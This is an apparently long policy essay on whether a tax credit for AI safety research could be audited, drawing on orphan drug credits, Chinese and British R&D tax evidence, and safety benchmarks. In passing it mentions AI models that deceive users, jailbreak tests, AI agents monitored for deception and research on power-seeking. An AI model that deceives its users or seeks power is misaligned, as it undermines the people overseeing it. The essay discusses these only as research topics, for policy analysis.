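Yin concluded that at least 25 percent of the trials attributed to the Orphan Drug Act came from companies artificially splitting common diseases into rare ones. This includes at least 10 percent that companies would have run anyway under the name of the common disease. The remaining 15 percent were new trials, but their drugs had markets too large to need the subsidy.

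The published article, Yin (2009), *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, measures this differently. Drugs for subdivisions of common diseases made up half of the total response to the Act, and companies would have done 10 percent of the research on them anyway. That is about 5 percent of the whole response, which Yin calls a modest inefficiency. In both papers, outright relabeling was a small part of the problem. The larger question is whether the government should have paid for so many drugs with big markets.

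Splitting a disease can reduce a company's sales, because the FDA bars companies from advertising a drug for uses it hasn't approved. Suppose a company would spend $200 million testing a drug, and calling the disease rare would earn it a $100 million credit. Splitting pays if the narrower approval reduces profit by $5 million a year for ten years, but not if it reduces profit by $20 million a year over the same period. This explains why companies mostly didn't split very common diseases. An AI company that describes part of a capability project as safety research gives up nothing comparable, because the description doesn't restrict what it can sell or to whom.

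Other countries and some members of Congress have tried to limit the practice. Japan grants orphan status only to drugs that are clinically superior to those already on the market, according to the Christensen Institute, a think tank. In 2017 a Senate committee wanted to deny the credit to companies that repurposed a mass-market drug, according to KFF Health News. BIO's *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021) reports that a House proposal that year would have denied the credit to any drug the FDA had already approved for another use.

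Yin suggests making companies repay some of the subsidy once sales outside the approved group reach a set level, but warns that this would discourage them from finding real new uses for a drug. Yin's repayment would depend on sales, which officials can measure, whereas Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to recapture tax benefits from unsafe AI developers would depend on an accident.

### Separating the credit from exclusive sales

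A company that gets orphan status becomes eligible for both the credit and seven years of exclusive sales. Yin's 68 percent therefore reflects the combined effect of the two, along with the grants and the other help. The six diseases that outgrew the limit don't help separate the credit's effect from that of exclusive sales, because new drugs for them lost both benefits together.

Yin attributes the effect to the credit because he thinks exclusivity added little for the many orphan drugs that already had patents. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* provides some support for this, citing research that found exclusivity extended the effective patent life of new orphan drugs by only 0.8 years on average.

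The average combines periods that differ, however. Bagley and colleagues cite a study which found that exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50 percent of orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2014. Yin's data end in 1994, so his assumption is weakest for the years he studied. Some companies still value exclusivity highly. In BioCentury's *Hopes, fears for Orphan Drug Act* (2024), an executive at Amicus, which makes drugs for rare diseases, called it the most powerful incentive in the Act.

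A credit for AI safety research would come without exclusivity. Adding exclusivity would defeat the purpose, because it would stop rivals from using a new safety technique for seven years. If exclusivity caused part of the increase in drug trials, a credit alone would buy less than the 77 cents per dollar calculated above.

### The cost of the credit and the cut in 2018

Claims for the credit rose from about $280 million in 2005 to about $1.5 billion in 2014, adjusted for inflation, according to Government Accountability Office figures in RAPS's *House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul*. The Treasury estimated that the credit cost $2.3 billion in 2017. Before Congress cut the credit, the Treasury expected it to cost more than $15 billion in 2027.

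The rate had stayed at 50 percent, so the growth came from more research qualifying. Before 2003 the FDA made fewer than 100 orphan designations a year, and in 2017 it made 476. Bagley and colleagues link the increase to the mapping of the human genome and to tests that identify small groups of patients. These advances let companies define rare diseases more finely, and high prices made small markets profitable. In one large insurance database, orphan drugs' share of brand-name drug spending rose from 7.3 percent in 1995–2005 to 20.6 percent in 2006–16. Bagley and colleagues question how many of these drugs still need the Act's help. An older study, *The US Orphan Drug Act*, found that at least 9 percent of orphan drugs had become blockbusters, which usually means sales above $1 billion a year.

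In 2017 the House voted to abolish the credit as part of a large tax bill, but the final law halved it. RAPS reported that Congress expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years.

The cut is the best opportunity to isolate the credit's effect, because it left exclusivity unchanged. It raised the cost of a trial after the credit from half of the full cost to three quarters. With an elasticity of 0.75, that increase would eventually reduce the number of trials by about a quarter.

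Yang compared trials of drugs for rare and common cancers from 2010 to 2019. The number of trials for rare cancers fell relative to common ones after the cut, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had only two years of data after the cut, and companies plan trials years ahead. A drug for a rare form of a common cancer can also qualify for the credit, so the cut may have reduced trials in both groups, which would blur the comparison.

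Other opinions rest on less evidence. Drug developers and scholars quoted in BioCentury's *Not so bad* didn't expect the cut to reduce investment much, since stronger incentives remained, while the Amicus executive said in 2024 that the cut "has to have had an impact". Pharma's Almanac's *From Market Failures to Lifesaving Innovations* points out that 52 percent of the drugs the FDA's main drug center approved in 2024 treated rare diseases, but this is weak evidence about the cut's effect, because companies started work on many of those drugs before 2018. A 2025 House bill, *Cameron's Law*, would restore the 50 percent rate.

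### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

For more than forty years, companies have known what qualifies for the orphan drug credit, and officials have been able to check whether a claim does. Four features of the drug industry make this possible, and AI safety research mostly lacks them.

#### An agency that decides what qualifies

The FDA decides whether a drug qualifies before the company can claim the credit, so tax officials are left to check dates and bills. The FDA's decision is also fairly easy, because it depends on how many people have the disease rather than on the company's opinion of its own research.

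No agency certifies AI safety research for this purpose. Congress would have to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or another body, the authority and staff to do so. That body's task would be harder than the FDA's, because it would have to judge the research itself. Splitting also shows that an expert agency can be misled, since the FDA couldn't observe in 2003 how widely a company expected to sell its drug.

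#### A category that officials can count

Congress first defined an orphan drug as one that would lose money. That definition came close to the economic reason for the subsidy, but companies barely used it. The later limit on patient numbers is cruder but easy to apply. The AI equivalent of the first definition is safety research that a company wouldn't do without help. Britain's AI Security Institute asks grant applicants to meet that test, but a tax office would struggle to apply it to every claim.

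AI safety has no equivalent of a patient count, since dollars and hours of computing don't show what the research was for. The government would need a list of research types precise enough that two reviewers would usually classify a project the same way, and it would have to revise that list. The definition of a rare disease has barely changed since 1984, but new technology let far more research fit it, and AI research is changing faster than medicine did.

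#### A product to sell

The orphan drug credit lowers the cost of developing a drug that a company then sells, often at a very high price. But many safety findings never become products. A company can hardly sell a proof that a training method is safe, or an experiment showing that a model might deceive its users.

In this respect, research on catastrophic risks resembles the rarest diseases, for which Yin found little lasting effect. A larger credit would help somewhat, but at 25 percent the company still needs a reason to pay the other 75 percent. Raising the reward would require another policy, such as a prize, a government promise to buy the result, or Arbel's credit for customers who choose certified AI.

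#### Tests that the law requires anyway

The orphan credit covers clinical testing "required by the Food and Drug Administration", according to *Tax credit for orphan drug research*, a page from the White House budget office. Although the tests are required, the credit often isn't a windfall like the one described earlier for required AI tests, because a company can avoid the trials by not developing the drug. Yin cites an estimate of $800 million to bring a drug to market, about two thirds of it for trials in people. In his model, the cost of proving that a drug works keeps companies out of small markets, and the credit offsets part of that cost.

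An AI developer that must test its model before release will usually release it even without a credit, because the tests cost little compared with the revenue. A credit would do more for research that no law requires, but officials find that research the hardest to check.

Drug trials are easy to check partly because regulators need the evidence for their own purposes. Each trial has a plan, a start date and patients, and the FDA reviews the results before the drug can go on sale. As Narotzki notes, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that AI safety lacks the clear regulatory endpoints that drugs have.

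In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that drugs work. When it added the orphan credit 21 years later, the FDA already had the reviewers and records needed to administer it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommend a safety credit partly because comparable regulation of AI seems out of reach. Without that regulation, the government would have to build much of the review system for the credit alone, which could cost a lot relative to a modest subsidy. Testing and reporting rules in the European Union and California may eventually supply part of that system.

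## How firms relabel spending

Splitting a common disease costs a drug company some sales, but moving an expense from one line of a tax return to another costs a company nothing unless an auditor objects. Economists have worried about this since the early years of the US research credit. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the concern to Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984) and Mansfield and Switzer (1985). Relabeling is hard to measure because it raises reported research spending just as doing more research does, but Chinese tax returns contain information that can be used to tell the two apart.

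### The Chinese tax threshold

China's InnoCom program taxes the companies it certifies as high-tech at 15 percent. The standard rate was 33 percent for domestic companies until 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. The 2008 reform set that share at 6 percent for companies with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for those with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3 percent for larger ones. The lower rate applies to the company's whole profit, so the threshold creates a notch, a sudden drop in the tax bill.

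Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 80 million and a research budget of 25 million, or 2.5 percent of sales. It pays tax at 25 percent and keeps 60 million yuan. If it spends another 5 million on research, its research budget reaches 3 percent of sales and its tax rate falls to 15 percent. Its profit falls to 75 million, but it keeps 63.75 million. If it instead relabels 5 million yuan of office expenses as research, it gets the lower rate while its profit stays at 80 million, and it keeps 68 million.

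#### Why bunching is evidence

Research budgets depend on a company's industry, products and plans, so without the program there should be about as many companies at 2.9 percent as at 3.1 percent. In the 2011 tax returns, Chen and colleagues found far more companies at the threshold than just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. Large companies bunched at 3 percent, medium ones at 4 percent and small ones at 6 percent, and no group bunched at another's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, started bunching only after the reform ended those rates. These patterns are hard to explain except by the tax cut.

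Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra research companies reported by fitting a smooth curve to the companies too far from the threshold to respond, then using it to predict how many companies would have been near the threshold without the program. In 2011, the program raised reported research near the threshold by about 25 percent among large companies, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones.

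#### Separating real research from office expenses

Bunching shows that companies reported more research, but they may not have done more. In Chinese accounts, research is part of administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. A company that hires more engineers has no obvious reason to cut its travel budget. But if it relabels travel as research, its other reported administrative expenses fall.

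Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. The drop was 1.4 percent of sales among small companies, 1.3 percent among medium ones, and 0.8 percent among large ones, which was about a quarter of the research spending large companies needed to qualify. Companies in each size group showed no drop at the thresholds for the other groups. They also didn't seem to understate their sales to make their research share look bigger, probably because the tax authority also had their customers' invoices.

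The companies that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't, so the drop doesn't directly measure relabeling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company decides whether to qualify, how much real research to add, and how much to relabel at the risk of punishment. They chose the parameter values that best reproduced the pattern in the tax returns. In the fitted model, relabeling accounts for 24.2 percent of the research spending that qualifying companies report. The share ranges from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42 percent at the ninetieth, and it is highest where real research would be hard to expand. Real research also rises, by 16 percent at the median company.

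The model uses data on large companies, which do more than 80 percent of the research. Some of the drop in office expenses could be legitimate, since a company that starts keeping careful accounts may find research it had recorded as administration. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, their other estimates hardly changed.

#### What the threshold suggests for a safety credit

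Firms relabel more spending when the subsidy is more generous. In simulations with the threshold at 6 percent of sales, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabeled share of research by almost 10 percentage points. Raising a safety credit from 25 to 50 percent to encourage neglected research would probably also increase relabeling.

Chen and colleagues also found that a notch can buy real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit when relabeling is easy. Companies must apply to InnoCom and go through a special audit, so officials watch a few companies closely instead of many loosely. This supports the notch that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, although the notch otherwise rewards waste. But only a few frontier developers would claim a safety credit, so officials could watch them closely without a notch.

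Relabeling even a modest share of total spending can also account for nearly all of the increase that a credit appears to produce. In the high estimate given earlier, a developer that would have spent $700 million on safety research reports $933 million after a 25 percent credit. If 24.2 percent of that were relabeled, $226 million of the $233 million increase would be fictitious. There is no evidence that an AI developer would relabel as much as these Chinese companies did.

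### What British auditors found

Britain measures misreported research unusually well because its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), investigates random samples of claims. Britain's research reliefs often pay companies in cash, and small and medium-sized companies had their own scheme until 2024.

The random checks showed that HMRC had underestimated error and fraud. It raised its estimate for 2020–21 from £338 million to £1.13 billion, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimated rate in the small-firm scheme rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent. The table combines these figures with later ones, chiefly from HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

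| Year | Error and fraud, all schemes | Share of spending, all schemes | Share of spending, small-firm scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2024–25 (projected) | £442 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | £475 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |

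(The last column of the two projected years covers mainly a narrower scheme for small companies that lose money and spend heavily on research.)

For the 2023–24 estimate, HMRC drew a random sample of 350 claims from small and medium-sized businesses, with extra weight on large claims because earlier rounds had found more problems in them. Caseworkers had finished 334 investigations and found spending that didn't qualify in 109 of them. HMRC then added an allowance for mistakes caseworkers had missed. The true overall rate could be from 3.8 to 11.1 percent.

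HMRC left large businesses out of the random investigations because each has an HMRC compliance manager who already knows its claims well. For 2023–24, experienced caseworkers instead did desk reviews of 106 of their claims. The estimated rate was 1.3 percent, about a ninth of the rate in the small-firm scheme. It had been 0.8 percent the year before, when HMRC relied on assumptions rather than reviewing claims.

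HMRC does not appear to publish error rates by sector. The nearest evidence comes from *In A Nutshell*, a blog post by Tax Cloud, a company that prepares research claims. After the rules tightened, the number of claims fell most among companies spending less than £20,000, particularly in sectors that do little research, such as arts, recreation and hospitality. Many of the bad claims probably came from these companies, though the fall in claims does not measure their error rate.

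#### Whether the reforms worked

Since August 2023 companies have had to file a form describing their research projects. HMRC also put more staff on checking claims. Most companies use one merged scheme for accounting periods starting from April 2024. HMRC credits these changes for the lower rates.

They probably helped, but the largest fall in the error rate, from 17.6 to 9.9 percent, happened before companies had to file the form. The next fall, to 6.4 percent, happened partly because less of the money went through the small-firm scheme and more through the scheme that large companies mostly used, where the error rate was always lower. If the split had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen only to about 7.8 percent. Figures after 2023–24 are projections, and HMRC expects to measure the effect of the merged scheme only after random checks on 2025–26 claims, probably in its 2028–29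 report.

The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that Britain's public auditor again qualified his opinion on the accounts because of fraud and error in research reliefs, as he has every year since 2019–20.

The reforms also burdened honest companies. Taylor Wessing's *Check your tax return* reported that nearly half of recent claims risked being invalid because companies had left out the new form. CIOT, the professional institute for British tax advisers, said in *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* that its members had sent it many reports of HMRC's bulk checks causing difficulties for companies doing genuine research. The number of claims in the small-firm scheme fell by 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23, according to HMRC, and some of the companies that stopped claiming may have been doing real research.

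These error rates do not necessarily contradict the British studies described earlier, which found that the same small-firm relief produced many more patents. Those studies looked at medium-sized companies when the relief was much smaller. Total claims grew from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, and much of the later abuse came from companies that did no research.

### What American tax officials ask

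Recent US publications on the research credit include no comparable estimate from a random sample, but the credit's rules show where companies and officials are likely to disagree. Companies claim the general research credit on Form 6765. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require a company to meet the credit's tests separately for each "business component", meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses. Substantially all of the work on a component must be part of a process of experimentation.

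A company that defines a component broadly can include routine work along with the experiments, but if the definition is too broad, experimentation may make up too small a share for the component as a whole to qualify. The credit also excludes adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, which in software can be hard to tell from improving the product.

#### Software for the company's own use

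The IRS applies stricter rules to software that a company develops for its own finance, personnel or support functions. To qualify for the credit, this software must be innovative, involve significant economic risk and have no commercial substitute. Software used by both staff and outsiders counts as internal unless the company can show which part only outsiders use. Under certain conditions, the company may count 25 percent of the cost of the part it can't separate toward the credit.

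If an AI developer builds a program that watches its own AI agents for signs of deception, the company could argue in good faith that the program is a research tool, which would exempt it from the stricter test. An IRS examiner could argue, also in good faith, that it is a support service, like office security. The credit for the whole project could depend on which classification applies.

#### Reporting by project

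In Section G, a new part of the form, companies break down their research spending by business component. The IRS made it optional for the 2025 tax year and mandatory from 2026, so the first compulsory reports will arrive in 2027. Small claimants are exempt. Other companies must list their components from the largest down until they have covered 80 percent of their qualified expenses or listed 50 components. They must also divide wages among direct research, supervision and support, as the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert explains. Under criteria announced in 2021, the IRS already required a breakdown by component from companies that claimed refunds, according to PwC's *Revised Form 6765 significantly expands reporting requirements*. In Britain, companies report their ten largest projects by value, according to HMRC's *Research and Development Communication Forum Minutes*.

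This kind of reporting should help officials notice a restaurant that claims to do research, but it would reveal much less about claims for a safety credit. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion of its $6 billion in qualified expenses on one new model. If it reports the model as a single component, one line covers 83 percent of its research and doesn't show the safety experiments separately. Splitting wages by role doesn't help, since safety and capability researchers both do direct research.

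### Fraud, favorable readings and honest disagreement

Official figures combine fraud and error, which call for different responses. Fraud means claiming for research that a company knows it didn't do. In the first British random checks, about half of the claims had problems, but caseworkers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent, and those claims made up less than 5 percent of the money. Fraud is hard to prove, so its true share may be higher. Almost one in three sampled claims contained no qualifying research, according to notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, and error was slightly more common when a specialist agent had helped. Some of those companies presumably believed what their agents told them.

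The remedy for fraud is to investigate and punish those responsible, including the agents who organize it. TaxWatch's *New statistics show HMRC’s clampdown on R&D claims beginning to take effect* describes an unannounced raid on a large claims agent that could lead to criminal charges against its directors. Companies that misunderstood the rules need clearer guidance and a form that requires them to describe the research before they claim.

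A company can also follow the rules but interpret them in whichever way pays it most. Suppose a law gives a safety credit for "evaluation", and a developer already runs a large department that tests each model for its customers before release. The developer could claim for the whole department. Auditors and prosecutors could not act, because the claim would break no rule. The government would have to change the law, by narrowing the category or subsidizing it less. The British error figures exclude such claims, even those that produce little new research, because they comply with the rules.

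In other cases, competent and honest people disagree about how to classify a project. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may look like alignment research to one reviewer and product development to another. Punishing a company for calling it alignment research would discourage claims for useful work. The program would do better to settle the classification before the project starts, or to allow a fixed fraction of the cost when a project serves both purposes, as the IRS does with its 25 percent rule for software. A fixed fraction is crude, and it would need to be low because a company could exploit it by adding a little safety work to a capability project.

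Treating all these cases alike can do harm. Complaints from British tax advisers suggest that bulk checks meant to stop bogus claims also caught companies doing real research. Leniency in doubtful cases, however, makes it more profitable for firms to interpret the rules in their own favor.

### Whether AI developers would behave like small claimants

The British small-firm figures are a poor guide to frontier AI developers. Many of the bad claims came from companies that had no research to report, whereas a frontier developer spends billions on research and would have little need for an agent who sells dubious claims. Large British businesses had an error rate of 1.3 percent, and the AI companies likely to claim a safety credit would be bigger than most of them. There would be perhaps five or ten claimants, so the government could audit all of them every year. Arbel's argument about reputation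 also has some force here, since a developer that had faked safety research would face far worse publicity than a hotel that had claimed for a new menu.

But the low error rate for large British companies comes from a subsidy for research in general. A company that does real research has little reason to misdescribe it, because most of it qualifies either way. A safety credit would draw a line inside the research budget, with a large amount of similar work on the unsubsidized side. The Chinese program also tempted companies to move spending across such a line, and even its large companies relabeled about a quarter of what they reported. (A large company in that study could have sales of only $30 million, so it is not a close match either.)

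A small change in what a firm counts as safety research can substantially increase its credit. The developer in the earlier example spends $12 billion on research, $700 million of it on safety. If it counted one more percentage point of its research as safety, its claim would grow by $120 million, or about a sixth, and a 25 percent credit would pay it another $30 million. Anthropic used best-effort labels to measure its own safety share, so a change of this size could come from an honest revision of the labels.

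Large companies also have good tax lawyers, who are more likely to find a favorable reading of the tax rules than to commit fraud. Journalists can follow a model's release, but public scrutiny might not catch these readings because US tax returns are confidential. Frontier developers would probably commit much less fraud than small British claimants, and most of their relabeling would come from favorable readings and honest disagreement, which more investigators would do little to reduce.

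The Chinese test for relabeling would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. A manufacturer doesn't have to cut its office expenses to do more research, so the drop in those expenses suggested relabeling. An AI developer short of chips has to take computing from other work to do more safety research. If its records showed safety computing rising and product research falling by the same amount, it could have changed its priorities or only its labels. An auditor would have to look at the experiments to tell which.

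## Defining AI safety research so that claims can be checked

Before auditors can examine a company's experiments, the law has to define which experiments count as safety research. That is hard because much safety work also makes AI models more useful, so a credit for it can subsidize capability research.

Training a model on people's choices between its answers is the clearest case of safety research overlapping with product development. People tend to reject answers that would help someone commit a crime and to prefer answers that are correct, complete and easy to follow. The same training therefore makes a model both less likely to cause harm and easier to sell, and its cost is hard to split between the two effects.

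### How much safety work also sells products

Papers on enhancing human feedback made up 39 percent of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted up to July 2024. That category includes methods that companies already use and speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor the proven methods, which bring benefits sooner.

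Other safety work has commercial uses too. For example, testers often improve a model's performance on a task to find out what it could do. By contrast, research on stopping AI systems from seeking power could make them less useful, because it limits how they pursue a goal. Only 3 of the 80 papers were about preventing power-seeking.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research by five companies up to March 2025 and finds that it increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. The paper counts studies of products already in use as safety research, whereas Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work on building safer systems. A tax law would also have to specify whether studies of products in use qualify.

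### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If officials could measure safety separately from capability, they could ignore what a company called its research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether the usual safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) make this possible. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of twelve general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capability.

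In the table, 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
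| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for a weapon | −87.5% |

General capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench behaved like another capability test. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in about half of the safety benchmarks. A company can score better on these by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They add that researchers applying for safety grants already have a reason to do this. A tax credit would give companies the same reason.

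*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports how up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 scored on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each record is unsafe. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time. It scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

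How closely R-Judge tracked capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. In a sample of nine models, that second correlation had been 0.85. A company that could choose the scoring method and the comparison models could therefore present the same benchmark as a measure of either safety or capability.

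### Three claims

Suppose a developer files three claims for a 25 percent credit:

- **A preference-training run for a commercial chatbot, $30 million.** Experiments on refusing dangerous requests take $3 million of this, and the rest makes the chatbot more helpful.
- **An interpretability tool, $10 million.** It traces which parts of a model produce a false answer. The safety team wants it for detecting deception, and product engineers will use it to fix errors.
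- **A weapons test, $5 million.** Before releasing a new model, the company tests whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Altogether, $18 million of the spending is safety research and $27 million is ordinary product development.

### A list of eligible fields

The simplest way to define AI safety research is to list the areas that qualify, as in the 2025 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has eight. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed list of 105 research topics in 20 categories, drawn up after consulting about 15 experts. Officials have less to interpret in an entry such as evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than in a word like "alignment".

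O'Brien and colleagues then asked experts to rate the topics for importance and likely progress. Those weapons evaluations came second on the two combined, although only three people rated them. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, and it would also interest anyone planning a larger model. Experts' views of what matters for safety therefore don't tell officials which work companies would fund anyway.

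If the list includes alignment, all three claims qualify in full. If Congress leaves out preference training, only the tool and the weapons test qualify, and the company would have a reason to describe parts of the $30 million run as something on the list. It could call them evaluation, for example, since each comparison of two answers is also a small test of the model.

Lists also go out of date. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while robustness, defenses and related work rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. Officials would have to revise the list every few years, and companies would lobby over each revision.

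### A test of purpose

The general research credit's purpose test asks whether research aims to improve a product or process. Copying that test would favor the wrong claims. The preference-training run would pass because it improves the chatbot, but the weapons test might fail if the company used the result only to decide whether to release the model.

A safety credit could instead require that a project's main purpose be to reduce harm. But officials can't observe a company's purpose, so they would rely on documents the company writes. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. A company could strengthen its claim to the credit by moving its preference-training staff into the safety department without changing anything else.

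Evidence of what the company did is harder to fake. Officials could ask who requested the project, whose budget paid for it and whether a product launch depended on it. On that evidence, the weapons test qualifies and the preference-training run does not. The tool is a close call, because the safety team asked for it but product engineers may use it more.

Trusting only claims backed by a well-known safety organization would miss most of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 954 safety papers for 2026, of which only 150 had a dedicated safety organization or funder behind them.

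### A test of results

Congress could pay only for research that improves safety by more than the accompanying gain in capability would explain. Officials might adapt Ren and colleagues' method. Suppose a safety score rises by 4 points for each one-point rise in the capability score among existing models. A new technique raises a model's capability score by 2 points and its safety score by 9. The extra capability explains 8 of those 9 points, so only 1 counts as a safety gain.

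This rule handles the three claims badly. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the company couldn't show that its interpretability tool improved anything. The weapons test doesn't change the model, so the test would score zero even if its results stopped a dangerous release. The preference-training run would look like capability research on MT-Bench but might look like safety research on a jailbreak test, so the company would choose the jailbreak test.

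A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of 18 models, but it wrongly flagged 96 percent of the harmless records in R-Judge.

The company would also learn whether it had earned the credit only after spending the money, so it would avoid uncertain projects, including some of the best safety research. Benchmarks are more useful as a warning. If a claimed safety technique mainly raises scores that track capability, an auditor has a reason to look more closely.

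### Approval in advance

Norway and the Netherlands approve projects in advance for their general research credits, and the US Food and Drug Administration designates orphan drugs before companies claim the orphan drug credit. For AI safety, a panel of experts could read each plan and divide projects that serve both safety and another purpose. In the preference-training run, it could approve the $3 million of experiments on dangerous requests and refuse the other $27 million.

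A company could still move costs into the approved part. If the same 50 people work on the experiments and on the rest of the training run, it can charge more of their time to the experiments. The panel would need to approve a budget, a staff list and an amount of computing as well as the research idea. Vague plans are also risky, since approval for "studying how preferences affect model behavior" could cover almost any commercial training run.

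A developer that has finished a model won't want to wait ten weeks for the panel to approve a weapons test, so the panel would have to approve a year's testing program at once. It would also have to decide whether to pay for tests that the company has already promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models before release. If the panel refused to pay for promised tests, companies would gain by promising less. The panel would do better to credit the cost of designing new tests but not of running existing ones, whatever the company has promised.

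The workload looks manageable. Ten developers with 40 projects each would file 400 plans a year, about half the 800 applications that Britain's Alignment Project received. But the panel would need reviewers from the same small group of experts.

### Publication

Requiring claimants to publish their results, as the 2025 proposal does, makes the most sense for the interpretability tool, because other developers could run the tool on their own models.

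The company behind the preference-training run could publish a good paper on the $3 million of experiments and still claim for all $30 million, so a paper may prove little. Publications also can't show how a company divides its research between safety and other work. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that the safety share was falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and that labs rarely publish the work that improves their best models. A company that withholds that work can therefore appear to devote more of its research to safety than a company that publishes it.

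Publishing the weapons test might teach someone how to make a weapon, and later models might learn the answers in training, which would ruin the test.

Claimants could instead give a full report to a government agency and publish a version without the dangerous details. The agency should decide what to leave out, because a company that made the decision itself could call anything commercially valuable a security risk.

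### Audit and repayment

An auditor could count how many of the comparisons in the preference-training run involved dangerous requests, and look at the tool's records to see who used it. Checking the weapons test would take more expertise, because a tester can make a model look harmless by giving it too few attempts or poor instructions.

Delaney and colleagues warn that companies might design tests that appear rigorous but are easy to pass. Outside testers might do the same if companies prefer to hire lenient ones, as also happens in financial auditing. A government agency should therefore choose the auditor, even if the claimant pays.

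Audits deter bad claims only if getting caught costs enough. Suppose the company claims the $27 million of ordinary development as safety research and collects $6.75 million, and auditors catch such claims one time in four. If it only has to return the money when caught, it gains about $5.1 million on average. The repayment would have to be more than four times the credit to make the claim a losing bet. In general, if auditors catch a share *q* of wrong claims, then

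repayment needed to deter a wrong claim = credit ÷ *q*

That penalty would be unfair to a company that honestly disagreed with an auditor about a project. Advance approval makes it easier to tell honest disagreement from abuse. A company that followed its approved plan should owe nothing, even if a later panel would have rejected the plan. One that charged other work to the plan should pay the penalty. A company that claimed the credit in good faith without clear guidance could return it with interest.

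A company also shouldn't have to repay a credit because its research turns out to be useful. If the company had to repay the credit for its interpretability tool once product engineers adopted it, it would have a reason to keep the tool from them or not to build it.

### Which costs count

According to the IRS, the general research credit covers only the kinds of spending that the law names. The table applies the general credit's current rules to a 25 percent safety credit.

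| Spending of $100 on | Under the general credit's rules | Safety credit on the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' wages | Counts in full | $25.00 |
| Rented computers | Counts in full | $25.00 |
| Chips the company owns | Doesn't count | $0 |
| Outside researchers or testers | 65% counts | $16.25 |
| AI agents on rented chips | The rental counts | $25.00 |
| AI agents on owned chips | Doesn't count | $0 |

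#### Wages

The research credit covers wages for doing, directly supervising or directly supporting research. Under the text of the law on GovInfo, if substantially all of a person's work in a year qualifies, all of it does. If a safety credit used the same rule with an 80 percent threshold, a company could claim all the wages of a researcher who spent 80 percent of the year on safety and the rest on a product. Counting only the hours spent on safety would prevent this but require better timekeeping.

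#### Computing

The law also covered rent on other equipment until 1986, according to The Tax Adviser, but has since covered only rent on computers. The payment must go to someone else, so a company earns no credit for using its own chips. Buying chips doesn't qualify either, because the law's definition of supplies excludes equipment that a company depreciates over several years.

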